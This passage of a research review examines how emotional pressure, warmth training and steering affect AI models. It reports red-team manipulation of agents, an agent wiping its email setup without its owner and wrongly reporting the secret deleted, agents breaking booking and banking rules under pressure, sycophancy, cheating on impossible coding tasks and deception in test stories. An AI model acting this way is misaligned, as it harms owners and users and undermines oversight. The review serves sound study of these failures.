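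Varying whether the suffering is relevant to the request would help to distinguish these accounts. The user who wants to get into his sister's email account could say in one version that he fears for her life, and in another that his dog died that morning. Only the sister's danger suggests a good purpose. If the dog's death also makes the model more likely to help, something other than its estimate of the user's purpose must be affecting its response.

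Researchers could look for the same thing inside the model. Jordan cites work from 2025 which found that models encode how harmful a request is separately from whether to refuse it. The measure used by Miao and colleagues tracks only refusal, so it cannot show whether a model that complies still encodes the request as harmful. Measuring both would show this. If a plea lowers the harmfulness reading along with the tendency to refuse, the model probably now encodes the request as less harmful. If the harmfulness reading stays high while the refusal weakens, the model is behaving more like the supervisors in Batson's experiment, who acted against a principle they still accepted.

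Either imitation or a conflict in training could explain that second pattern. To tell them apart, researchers could test one model at several stages of training. Before any training in helpfulness or refusal, they could have it continue stories in which a clerk or a pharmacist has to turn someone away, some with a plea and some without, and count how often the character gives in. If pleas already make a large difference at that stage, the model learned the pattern from human writing. If the difference appears only after people begin rating its replies, and grows as that training continues, the ratings are the more likely cause.

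## Guilt and pressure applied to AI agents

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes what went wrong when twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to manipulate six AI agents on a private chat server. Each agent had an email account, files, and memory that lasted between conversations.

The agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to messaging apps and to a computer it can control. Four agents, including Ash, used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The other two, Doug and Mira, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner who set it up and controlled it, but other people on the server could also talk to it.

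### A complaint that kept growing

Ash had published an account of its first week's work that named six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, wrote in a public channel that he was extremely upset and felt that Ash had violated his privacy. He had no authority over Ash, which belonged to another researcher, Chris, but he could reasonably ask it to remove his name. Ash apologised and offered to do so.

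Alex said this was not enough and demanded the full document, which Ash showed him. He insisted that Ash delete what it had stored about the researchers, and it removed their names, email addresses and research descriptions from its memory files. When he asked to inspect the main memory file, Ash refused to show him all of it but listed what it had removed. It offered to delete the whole file, then withdrew the offer as disproportionate, and Alex accused it of lying. Finally, he told it to leave the server. Ash agreed, although only an administrator could remove it, and began turning other users away.

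Chris lost some of the working notes of his agent, Ash, and for more than an hour Ash kept promising to leave instead of doing its job. Chris ended the episode with one message, telling Ash that the server was its own and that it could throw out anyone who wanted it gone. Ash replied that it would stay.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that Ash gave in because developers train models to be helpful and to respond to distress. That is plausible, but nobody made the same demands calmly for comparison. Alex also used arguments, and he exploited real contradictions in what Ash had told him. Ash's early concessions may have made later ones more likely, as happened when Meincke and colleagues got chatbots to grant an easier request first. But Ash refused to erase its memory file completely, even when Alex offered to forgive it in return.

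### A mailbox wiped to keep a secret

Natalie Shapira, who had no authority over the AI agent Ash, emailed it a made-up password and asked it to keep the secret. Ash agreed, but then revealed in a public channel that a secret existed. She asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, and as she kept pressing, it suggested resetting its whole email account. She approved, then confirmed when Ash asked.

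The reset wiped the email program on Ash's computer and cut Ash off from its mail. Chris, whom Ash had not consulted, had to reinstall a system that had taken a long time to set up. Ash reported that it had deleted the secret, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Ash could have asked Shapira to change the password instead.

Shapira relied on persistence and on Ash's promise and did not claim to be suffering, so the episode is better evidence of eagerness to oblige than of exploited sympathy. Ash paused before doing something drastic, but it asked the wrong person for permission.

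Another researcher, Aditya, complained that Ash had mishandled his emails and disregarded his privacy, then said he was running out of time. Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the text of nine that belonged to other people.

### Agents that resisted

Doug and Mira did better when a researcher emailed them, posing as their owner, Andy. The researcher said an impostor had taken over Andy's chat and email accounts, and asked the agents to stop obeying the "fake" Andy. Both refused and identified the message as an attempt to manipulate them.

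The two agents then checked by asking Andy's chat account, which was one of the accounts the email said an impostor controlled. They made the right decision, but they could not have known that from this check, because a thief using the account would also have confirmed that he was Andy. Both agents rejected the other kinds of proof the researcher offered, so a real owner who had lost his accounts would have had no way to regain control.

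Ash did refuse to send an email with a forged sender address, even after Shapira flattered its technical skill and assured it that nobody would be hurt.

These cases do not show how often agents give way, because the researchers were looking for single examples of failure and did not record every attempt that the agents resisted. Even agents running on the same model behaved differently. When Shapira asked Doug and Mira to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied.

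The setup also made failure more likely. OpenClaw's security advice is to keep untrusted people away from an agent's chat channels, but the researchers invited them in and gave the agents almost unlimited control of their computers. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* also reports that an independent audit gave OpenClaw 2 points out of 100 for security.

Some details in *Agents of Chaos* have changed since publication. The original version described two agents exchanging messages for at least nine days, but the corrected version puts the exchange at about an hour. The researchers have published logs of the main conversations, so readers can check the two episodes with Ash.

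### How often pressure works

Experiments with repeated trials give mixed results. In *Concordat* (2026), customer-service agents had to get a customer's agreement before changing a booking. Under pressure from impatient customers, an agent using Claude Haiku broke this rule in 29 of 128 runs, and one using GPT-4.1 broke it in 13 of 50. One customer who wanted to downgrade a family's flights told the agent to "just do it and stop asking", and the agent created a booking the customer had never requested.

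*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports a much smaller effect on banking agents. An impatient customer and a note about satisfaction targets raised rule violations from 8.8% to 9.7%, an increase that could be due to chance. The pressure was mild and the rules were unambiguous, which may explain why the effect was smaller.

Instructions can help some models resist pressure. According to *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), when agents had no explicit mandate, urgent requests from an employee pushed every model's rate of following the rule towards zero. With a mandate designed to counter adversarial pressure, Qwen 3.5 Flash followed the rule every time. Kimi K2.5, the model behind Ash, followed it 71% of the time, or 39% when the scenario included a small fine.

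AI agents also behave badly without pressure. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested eight models in simulated economies. OpenAI's o3-mini broke safety rules in 18.0% of cases when nobody asked it to and in 33.2% when another character pressed it. GPT-5.4 broke them in 11.4% of cases when nobody asked it to and in 9.4% under pressure. All eight models broke rules in at least 10% of cases without being asked, and a defence that looks for manipulative messages cannot prevent those failures.

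The pressure in these experiments came mostly from urgency, insistence and business demands, so they provide little evidence of how an agent would respond to someone in pain.

### The shop that gave things away

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic put a language model in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over a workplace chat service. Most of the customers were Anthropic employees, many of whom enjoyed trying to trick it.

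In the first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, customers talked Claudius into issuing many discount codes and giving away items, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of Claudius's customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced it would end discount codes, but offered them again within days. It did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions for making harmful substances. Anthropic speculated that training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant ordinary requests.

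This looks more like eagerness to please than sympathy. A shopkeeper moved by sympathy would do more for a customer who could not afford lunch than for one who kept asking. Claudius gave discounts to well-paid staff, and Anthropic's accounts include no pleas of hardship. To test this, a researcher could have customers ask for the same discount with equal persistence, some saying they were short of money and others giving no reason. If both groups got the same discounts, sympathy would not explain the generosity.

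The second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock, and could collect payment before ordering an item. Anthropic also told it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. The shop now had few losing weeks, and Anthropic counted the new procedures among the most effective changes.

Another change was to give Claudius a manager, an AI agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Some of the generosity had therefore shifted to refunds and credits, which cost the shop an item's full price. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

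Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions together, and staff were also getting tired of pressing for deals, so the better results do not show that Claudius had become much harder to persuade. It still accepted one employee's unsupported claim that a whole department had voted on a name for the new manager. After further confusion, it announced that an employee called Mihir was now the chief executive.

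### Radicalisation in conversation

Pressure led Claudius and Ash to give things up, and it might also change the opinions an agent expresses and how strongly it expresses them. Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* by having one language model try to make another more extreme. The target played a human character built from a real respondent's answers to an American social survey. The researchers created 3,309 such characters and used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, for both roles.

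The study compared two kinds of influence. In "resonance", the influencer strengthened a belief the character already treated as important, such as the value of time outdoors. In "persuasion", the influencer promoted a belief the character cared little about, chosen from a list that included "Mountains are more inspiring than beaches". In control conversations, the influencer discussed the same belief neutrally.

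The conversations lasted 30 turns. Every five turns, the researchers asked the target how important the belief was and how warmly it felt towards supporters and opponents. They also asked how much money and time it would give to the cause, whether it would join a protest that might turn violent, and whether it would go to war. The answers did not become part of the conversation.

To compare the two kinds of influence, Seckin and colleagues calculated

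Δ = (*R*<sub>influence</sub> − *R*<sub>control</sub>) − (*P*<sub>influence</sub> − *P*<sub>control</sub>),

where *R* is the average score under resonance and *P* the average under persuasion. Suppose the target rates a belief's importance at 4.6 out of 5 after resonance and 3.9 in the control conversation, and at 2.4 and 2.1 in the persuasion pair. Then Δ is 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4, which means resonance had the larger effect.

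Both kinds of influence made the answers more extreme, and Δ was positive on all six measures. A second small model, Qwen3 8B, produced similar results. The researchers also tried specific tactics under resonance, including arousing emotion, offering emotional support and flattery. All worked, but none was consistently best, so the experiment gives no reason to think emotional appeals are especially good at radicalising models.

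The comparison between resonance and persuasion has a weakness, because the beliefs differed in more than their importance to the character. It is easier to imagine someone giving up evenings and money for better jobs than for the superiority of mountains. A fairer test would give the same belief to characters who cared about it and characters who did not.

The target may also have been copying the influencer's fervour. The researchers told the influencer to act as if it would pay $10,000 a month and spend 80 hours a week on the belief. To rule out a general drift towards higher numbers, they also asked the target about other beliefs. Its answers about a related belief rose too, while its answers about an unimportant one stayed fairly stable. This doesn't rule out copying, because a model that had learned to sound fervent about one subject would probably sound fervent about a closely related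 one.

These answers are weak evidence of how an AI agent would act. The target had no money to give and no tools, and it was playing a person who might have both. Changing the wording of the question about war changed the results. By the end of the resonance conversations, 6% to 8% of answers pointed out that the target was an AI instead of answering as a person would. Ash also gives reason for caution, since it announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding and then replied to the next person who wrote.

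The answers are still some evidence of how an agent would behave, because an agent acts by writing text that software carries out. A model that writes "I would donate" might also write the command to make a payment. Researchers could test this by giving the target a small budget and a payment tool, then comparing its spending with its answers.

### Why a concession costs more

Christoph Riedl, one of the researchers behind *Agents of Chaos*, says in Northeastern University's *They wanted to put autonomous AI to the test* that correcting a misunderstanding is not enough once an agent has taken real action. Chris could send one message to overrule Ash's promise to leave the server, but he had to repair the email system by hand.

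A concession stored in an agent's memory can also affect later conversations. One researcher persuaded Ash to help write a set of rules for the server and to keep a link to them in its memory. The researcher could still edit the rules, and later added a list of banned members. When asked to enforce the list, Ash removed several people from the server, including Shapira. The original agreement seemed harmless, but it let someone without authority keep influencing what Ash did.

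Ash's suspicion did not carry over between channels. When another researcher changed their display name to "Chris", Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID did not match and refused to obey. In a new private channel, where Ash had no record of that exchange, it accepted the same false name and deleted its memory and settings files on the impostor's orders.

Agents also deal with several people who have different levels of authority. The man on the railway platform asks the woman for her own money, which she is entitled to give away, whereas Ash was giving away things that belonged to Chris. Shapira and colleagues say the agents had no reliable way to tell an owner from a stranger and tended to satisfy whoever was most urgent, recent or coercive.

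### Checking who may ask

One possible defence is to judge whether a plea is sincere. That is difficult even for people who can see the other person's face or phone a hospital to check a story, and it would not have settled Alex's case. Whether or not he was truly upset, he was entitled to have his name removed from the post but had no right to order Chris's agent off the server.

An authority check determines whether a person is allowed to have what they request. The result does not depend on how well they describe their distress, so a more moving message does not make approval more likely. Calling a relative back on a saved number is a similar check.

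Writing the owner's name into an agent's instructions is not enough, because a language model receives instructions and other people's messages as one stream of text, and a message can imitate an instruction. It is safer for separate software to check the account's permanent ID before the agent can use a sensitive tool. *Concordat* applies a similar idea to consent by withholding the tools that change a booking until the customer has agreed. In its first test of Haiku under pressure, the model tried only once to make a change before the customer had agreed, and the software blocked it.

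An attacker who takes over the owner's account will pass such checks, and an owner who has lost the account will fail them. The checks also do not settle what an authorised person should get. Any customer could ask Claudius for a discount, and Claudius was allowed to give one. Software could set a minimum price, but above that price the decision would still depend on how the model responded to the request.

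An agent can check a person's authority and still treat them warmly. Ash could have apologised to Alex, removed his name from the post and told him that Chris would have to decide on the rest.

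## Language models trained to be warm

Warmth training is further training that makes a language model's replies sound more caring. Companies that sell AI companions want that tone, and so do many developers of general chatbots, since people now bring them personal troubles as well as questions. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute trained five models to sound warmer and measured how often they then got facts wrong. *Nature* published a revised version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, in April 2026. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user even when that means being inaccurate or breaking its rules.

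### How the researchers made the models warmer

The researchers started with 3,667 replies from 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had made public. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each reply as if the user's closest friend were speaking and to keep every fact. The instructions also asked for reassurance, informal language, the word "we" and validation of the user's feelings. The researchers compared 50 rewritten replies with the originals, then trained five models from 2024 on the rewritten conversations: Llama 3.1 in two sizes (8B and 70B), Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o.

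To check that the training had worked, the researchers used an older model, GPT-2, to estimate how much more likely each reply was to follow words such as "My friend said" than "The stranger said". Scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so they tested the models after two passes. Human raters also found the new replies warmer.

The training only taught the models to write in the tone of a caring friend. It did not reward them for leaving the user better off.

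### More wrong answers

Each model answered 500 trivia questions, 500 questions about common misconceptions, 500 medical questions and 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. GPT-4o marked the answers. On a sample of 235 answers, its marks matched one human marker's 90% of the time and another's 86% of the time.

Warm models made more mistakes on all four question sets. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. After adjusting for differences between models and question sets, Ibrahim and colleagues put the average rise at 7.4 points. When they asked the warm Mistral model whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina, it replied that many people believe he did and cited declassified American documents.

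Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) said in a press release that training chatbots to sound warmer makes them "up to 30% less accurate", a figure for the worst conditions. On plain questions, the training raised error rates by 15 percentage points for Mistral, 10 for Qwen, between 4 and 5 for GPT-4o and the larger Llama, and a quarter of a point for the smaller Llama.

The researchers also added a personal statement to each question. The average gap between warm and original models widened from 7.4 points to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness, and narrowed to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no reliable difference. When the user stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points.

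### One question asked in three ways

One person might ask a model whether the Earth is flat. A second might ask the same question and add that they think it is. A third might add this too, but first say that they feel down about everything lately. The table gives the share of wrong answers across all the questions the researchers asked in each of these ways, calculated from the accuracy figures in the 2025 version.

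| | Qwen, original | Qwen, warm | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 17.3% | 27.0% | 8.2% | 12.2% |
| With a false belief | 21.1% | 34.3% | 10.6% | 17.4% |
| With a false belief and sadness | 23.2% | 50.7% | 10.8% | 17.7% |

The false belief raised errors by about 4 points in the original Qwen and 7 in the warm one. Adding sadness raised errors by another 2 points in the original and 16 in the warm model, which was then wrong about half the time. With GPT-4o, the false belief also raised errors more in the warm version, but adding sadness raised them by less than half a point in either version.

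The average effect of sadness therefore doesn't represent every model. When the user held a false belief, sadness widened the gap a great deal for Qwen and both Llamas, but hardly at all for GPT-4o and Mistral. Anger and high stakes also affected the warm Qwen. Its error rate with a false belief was about 43% when the user was angry, and about 44% when the user said that a career or a contract depended on the answer.

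These results show that warm models are more likely to endorse a user's false beliefs, and that some do so more often when the user is sad. Someone who cared about a sad person's welfare would still correct a dangerous belief about medicine, so the warm models sounded sympathetic without helping the user.

The experiment tested factual accuracy, whereas a manipulator wants help that the model should withhold. The false statements in the experiment concerned facts that the models often knew, such as the shape of the Earth, but no chatbot can check the claim made by the user who wants to get into his sister's email account. A model that accepts the first kind of claim might also accept the second, but the experiment cannot establish that.

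### What the controls rule out

Further training can damage a model regardless of what the training teaches, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked for other causes of the warm models' errors. A general loss of ability is unlikely to explain them, because the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The exception was the smaller Llama, which fell from 63.8% to 55.2% on the knowledge test. Warm replies were also shorter, but errors still rose by 7.0 points after adjusting for length.

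The most informative check was to train three of the models (Qwen, the larger Llama and GPT-4o) on the same conversations rewritten in a direct, emotionally neutral "cold" style. If training on these conversations reduced accuracy regardless of style, the cold models should have become less accurate too. Across conditions, their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower.

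This makes warmth the likely cause, though the warm and cold replies differed in several ways. The instructions for the warm version called for validating the user's feelings, and a model may easily learn to validate the user's beliefs too. Researchers could test this by training a model on replies that are affectionate but never validate anything. If its accuracy did not drop, friendliness would not be the problem.

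Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a weaker and less consistent effect. With these instructions, the larger Llama's error rate fell by 4.4 points on plain questions but rose by 3.7 points when the user was sad and mistaken. Qwen's error rate rose in both cases, by 4.1 and 10.3 points.

### Whether warm models refuse less

Warmth training hardly changed how often the models refused harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set. This is the result most directly relevant to exploitation. The largest drop, from 95.4% to 93.5% in the bigger Llama, was within the margin of error. Mistral started at 51.5%, so its refusal rate could have moved far in either direction, but it rose only to 52.1%.

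A model can therefore learn to sound much more caring without becoming more willing to help with harm. But the requests in the experiment didn't include a sad story. Nobody tested a warm model on a borderline request that came with a plea, which is what a manipulator would try.

The training data may also have protected the models. Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately included conversations in which ChatGPT had refused a request, so that the models would not unlearn refusal, and the rewriting turned these into warm refusals. A company that trains a companion only on affectionate chat would leave out such examples.

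In the 2025 version's counts, however, the two Llama models declined far fewer medical questions after warmth training. Refusals fell from 633 to 50 for the larger model and from 708 to 56 for the smaller one. The other three models had no such drop. The researchers identified refusals by phrases such as "I can't" and "as an AI", so part of the fall may be a change of wording. Still, the two Llamas seem to have begun answering many medical questions they used to decline, and a test made up of harmful requests would not detect this.

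Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, repeated the warmth training on four small models and again tested their responses to harmful requests. The results were more mixed than the claim in their abstract that warmth training weakens safety. Two of the four models complied with more direct harmful requests after warmth training. On a second set, which included requests disguised by persuasion and other tricks, only one model complied more often. Training on an older collection of emotional conversations weakened safety more. For example, it raised Qwen's compliance with the direct requests from 40% to 75%, although it slightly lowered compliance in a Llama model that had already complied with almost every request.

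The two teams' results may differ because Cheung and Yang used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) twenty times as high. Their measure of harm was also crude. In the test of direct requests, a reply counted as compliance if it contained none of about thirty phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". A warm model that declined without using any of these phrases would count as complying, and one that said it was sorry to hear about the user's troubles before complying could count as refusing.

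### Training on difficult users

Cheung and Yang suspect that models learn to comply from ordinary warm conversations because the users in them are pleasant, so the assistant never has to be kind and firm at once. They had GPT-4o rewrite the users' messages to be blunt, sceptical and resistant to social pressure, and the replies to be warm and calming, so that the models could learn from examples in which the assistant was warm without giving in.

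Models trained this way complied less often on both tests than the original models did, and they still sounded warmer. Changing only the users' messages also made the models safer, but two of the four sounded colder than before.

The improvement over ordinary warmth training is less certain. Only three of the eight comparisons in this experiment pass the researchers' own threshold for statistical significance. Two of the four models also ended up less warm than their ordinarily trained counterparts, which could explain part of the gain. The paper's example of a "warm refusal" is odd. When asked for the best way to torture someone, the model replies that it is not sure what the user means and would be happy to help if they explained, which a persistent user would do.

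Cheung and Yang did not test whether their models agreed with false beliefs, and the models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 1.5 to 3.9 points. Their method is a promising way to preserve refusals, but it does not fix the loss of accuracy. To address this, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on data from people who are good at disagreeing kindly, such as skilled therapists. They say nobody yet knows whether either would work.

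### Steering a model towards empathy

Researchers can also make a model more caring without training it, by changing its activations while it writes, as Miao and colleagues did with refusal. Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025) did this with Llama 3.1 8B in *From Passive to Persuasive*. They subtracted the average activations for neutral messages from the average for emotionally supportive ones to get a direction representing emotional support. They then added a multiple of that direction to the model's activations, a method called steering.

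To find where in the model to add it, they first gave the model unfinished exchanges and traced which parts of the model made a sympathetic ending more likely than a callous one. In one exchange, someone says that floods have destroyed whole villages, and the other person replies "That's". For emotional support, an early layer and the last fifteen pieces of text mattered most.

Human raters gave the steered replies 3.50 out of 5 for emotional quality, compared with 2.38 for the unsteered model and 2.61 when the researchers applied the same direction everywhere. The groups were small (at most 46 replies each), and no difference was statistically significant in longer conversations. The raters did not judge whether the model had become easier to mislead or to talk into something.

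Anthropic's researchers did test sycophancy. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, and recorded its activations as it processed them. They averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed patterns that appear in unemotional text. This gave them a direction in the model's activations for each emotion concept, such as "loving", "calm" or "desperate". They stress that these directions do not imply that the model feels anything.

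The "loving" direction was active when users shared good or bad news, and most active in the sycophantic parts of the model's replies. To test whether it caused the sycophancy, the researchers steered the model towards and away from it. One user believed that their paintings predicted the future and was afraid to paint disasters. Without steering, the model explained coincidence and suggested painting something specific, dating it and seeing whether it came true. When steered towards "loving", the model told the user not to fear the gift. Steering away from "loving" produced a blunter version of the sceptical answer.

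Across the whole test, steering towards "loving", "happy" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. Strengthening "calm" also reduced cheating, so no setting is obviously safe. On programming tasks that were impossible to do honestly, the model cheated about 65% of the time when the researchers suppressed "calm" and about 10% when they strengthened it.

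This result supports the finding about warmth training with a different method, without rewriting replies or retraining the model. But the evidence comes from a single company's model and, as *Sparse Autoencoder Emotion Analysis in Gemma 3 1B* points out, from one way of extracting the directions. The sycophancy test measured whether the model gave in to mistaken or unlikely claims, not whether a more "loving" model would hand over something dangerous.

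Steering pushes one direction far beyond its usual strength, so it may exaggerate the conflict between affection and honesty. Sofroniew and colleagues also compared the model before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. In one prompt, a user says they have stopped talking to most people because only the AI really listens, and asks it not to object. The "loving" and "empathetic" directions were highly active in both versions. The earlier version expressed concern, but also said it was honoured by the user's trust and hoped to maintain their "special connection". The finished version told the user plainly that cutting off family and friends was a warning sign. It did not need to lose the "loving" direction to disagree, though this is only one prompt, which the researchers picked because training had changed the model's response so much.

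## Proposals to build empathy into AI

Training models to sound warmer also made them more likely to agree with users' mistakes. Some researchers want to give AI systems empathy that goes deeper than tone, because they think a powerful system without empathy would resemble a sociopath. Some of their proposals would make a system better at understanding what people feel, others would make it care what happens to them, and others would let someone's distress change the system's own state. A manipulator would have to approach each kind of system differently.

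### A model of attention

In *The Attention Schema Theory*, the Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano (2017) notes that the brain controls the body using a simplified model of the body's shape and position, which is how you know where your hand is with your eyes closed. He proposes that the brain also keeps a simplified model of its own attention, meaning the signals it is currently processing most deeply. This "attention schema" leaves out neurons and other mechanical details, so people describe their attention to an apple as a non-physical awareness of it. The theory explains why people claim to be conscious, but it does not explain how they could have experiences.

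People apply the same model to one another. To predict whether Frank will sit in a chair, you need to know whether he is aware of it. Graziano calls this ability to model another person's awareness the root of empathy and argues that computers without it are sociopaths. He says human sociopaths may know that other people have minds but do not perceive it automatically, so they treat people as objects. He later warned in a *Wall Street Journal* essay, quoted by Futurism, that a sociopathic machine able to make consequential decisions would be "powerfully dangerous". PRISM's *Michael Graziano*, a summary of a podcast interview, says he thinks current language models lack the stable self-models people have and almost certainly lack genuine emotions.

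*Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (Farrell, Ziman and Graziano, 2024) tested part of the theory on networks that sort photographs. These networks used the same kind of attention as language models, a set of weights that determines how much each part of the input affects the rest of the processing. The researchers trained some networks to predict their own attention as well as sort the photographs. They then trained each network to judge whether a record of another network's attention was real or shuffled.

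When neither network had a schema, the judgements were 52.8% accurate, barely better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 54.6% when only the judging network had a schema, 70.6% when only the network being judged had one, and 80.9% when both did. A schema therefore made networks a little better at judging others and much easier to judge.

Pairs of networks also coloured a picture together and lost points when they chose the same pixels. Two networks with attention schemas earned an average reward of 2.04, compared with 1.76 for two without. This supports the preliminary results on coordination in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023). In mixed pairs, the network without a schema coloured more and more pixels while its partner stayed cautious, apparently because the partner was easier to predict. Farrell and colleagues say that being easy to understand is probably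 a disadvantage in competition. It would probably also be a disadvantage against a manipulator, who competes with the target.

These experiments concern understanding and cooperation for a shared reward, so they do not show that an attention schema would make a system care about anyone. A bully, for example, attributes awareness to his victim without caring about him. *Awareness in robotics* (2024) describes ASTOUND, a project that aims to build a chatbot based on Graziano's theory. The project's main hypothesis is that the chatbot would understand language better, not that it would be kinder.

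### Something to lose

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue in *Preventing antisocial robots* that existing work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognise emotions and perform suitable responses, and that this promotes sociopathic behaviour. They call for "artificially vulnerable" agents instead. USC Dornsife, the college where co-author Antonio Damasio works, adds that human sociopaths at least fear repercussions for themselves, while AI has no pain or fear of death to restrain it.

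The proposal builds on homeostasis, the process by which a living thing keeps conditions such as its temperature within safe limits. A robot might have to keep its energy and physical condition within limits too. If harm to a person disturbed those conditions, the robot would have its own reason to prevent the harm.

Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man, another of Christov-Moore's co-authors, tested a simple version in 2024. They trained simulated agents to maintain their own wellbeing. Some agents could observe a partner's internal state, while for others the partner's state directly affected their own. Only the second group learned to help. This suggests that understanding another's need may not be enough to motivate help.

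But the simulation gave each agent its partner's true state. A chatbot receives only what a person types, so someone could trigger the same response by lying about being in trouble. Making an agent vulnerable also lets attackers threaten it with damage, since it must protect itself.

### Making a model represent itself and others alike

Carauleanu and colleagues at AE Studio, an American software company, use self-other overlap training to make a model process statements about another person more like statements about itself. The idea comes from brain research in which unusually altruistic people showed more overlap between their responses to their own pain and to other people's.

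Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, gave each model pairs of nearly identical prompts. One prompt said that the model wanted to steal an object and asked which room it would suggest to itself. The other said that Bob wanted to steal the object and asked which room the model would suggest to him. The researchers compared the model's activations at one layer and trained it to reduce

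*D* = (1/*n*) Σ (*a*<sub>self</sub> − *a*<sub>other</sub>)²,

where *n* is the number of activations and the sum runs over all of them. If the activations were (1, 3) for the model and (2, 1) for Bob, the squared differences would be 1 and 4, and *D* would be 2.5. Training adjusts the model to bring *D* closer to zero.

The main test used a story in which the model and a burglar called Bob both wanted an expensive object, and Bob asked which room it was in. The researchers counted it as deception if the model pointed Bob to the room with the cheap object. They also tried two other stories, a treasure hunt and an escape room. The table shows how often each model deceived Bob before and after training.

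| Model | Burglar | Treasure hunt | Escape room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% → 17.3% | 100% → 99.7% | 98.8% → 59.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% → 9.4% | 100% → 0% | 98.8% → 6.6% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% → 2.7% | 99.6% → 0% | 100% → 0.5% |

Asking the models to be honest made almost no difference. After training, Mistral and Gemma still correctly identified where Bob believed an object was, and CalmeRys did so 95.2% of the time, so the models could still distinguish themselves from Bob. Scores on a general test of conversation fell slightly for the two larger models.

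Deception fell sharply, but the honest answer in the burglar test was always the room with the expensive object, so a model that had only learned to name that room would also have scored as honest. Nobody in the test suffered or asked for sympathy, so the results provide little evidence about empathic concern.

Answering honestly also means telling a burglar where the valuables are, which is a poor result for anyone worried about exploitation. However, the test offered no option to refuse, and refusing would have been both honest and safe. Carauleanu and colleagues list adversarial settings as future work. AE Studio also funded the experiments by Farrell and colleagues, and its *What's Consciousness?* says its work with Graziano led in part to a *Wall Street Journal* article about sociopathic AI. The two lines of research are therefore not fully independent.

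### Units that respond to distress in self and other

Mirror neurons are brain cells that fire both when an animal acts and when it sees another animal do the same thing. In a master's dissertation, *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) looked for something similar in very small neural networks that learned a game about a frog and a toad. The two characters move forward together, and both get stuck if either runs out of energy. The networks learned from about six million game states to choose Frog's best move, which was sometimes to give Toad energy.

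Some units in the networks responded when either character was in distress. In the network that Wyrick examined most closely, one unit's average activation was 0.003 when neither character was in distress, about 0.04 when Toad was, and 0.13 when both were. A simple explanation is that the unit detected the number 9, which the game used to mark distress in both characters. Such a unit would respond when either character was in distress, and more strongly when both were.

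Signals from the shared units alone led mainly to leaping ahead, which protects Frog's own energy. Helping depended on units that identified Toad as the one in trouble, either alone or together with the shared units. This resembles the difference between personal distress and empathic concern in people. One tiny network is weak evidence about AI in general, but it illustrates why a shared distress signal does not guarantee help for the one suffering.

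### Maternal instincts and inferred preferences

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, made a broader proposal at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He said that AI systems should have something like maternal instincts, so that they would still care about people after becoming much more intelligent than them. He said the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He admitted that he did not know how to build this, so there is no mechanism or experiment to assess.

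A baby controls its mother largely by crying, which is an emotional appeal. This usually works well because the mother knows whose baby it is and the baby is not trying to deceive her. An AI system with millions of users would receive pleas from strangers, some of whom would be lying. A good mother also refuses some appeals, such as a toddler crying for a knife. Maternal care therefore includes judging what would be good for the child, which may be a problem when an AI is caring for an adult. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with Hinton's maternal framing and said that AI should preserve human dignity and agency.

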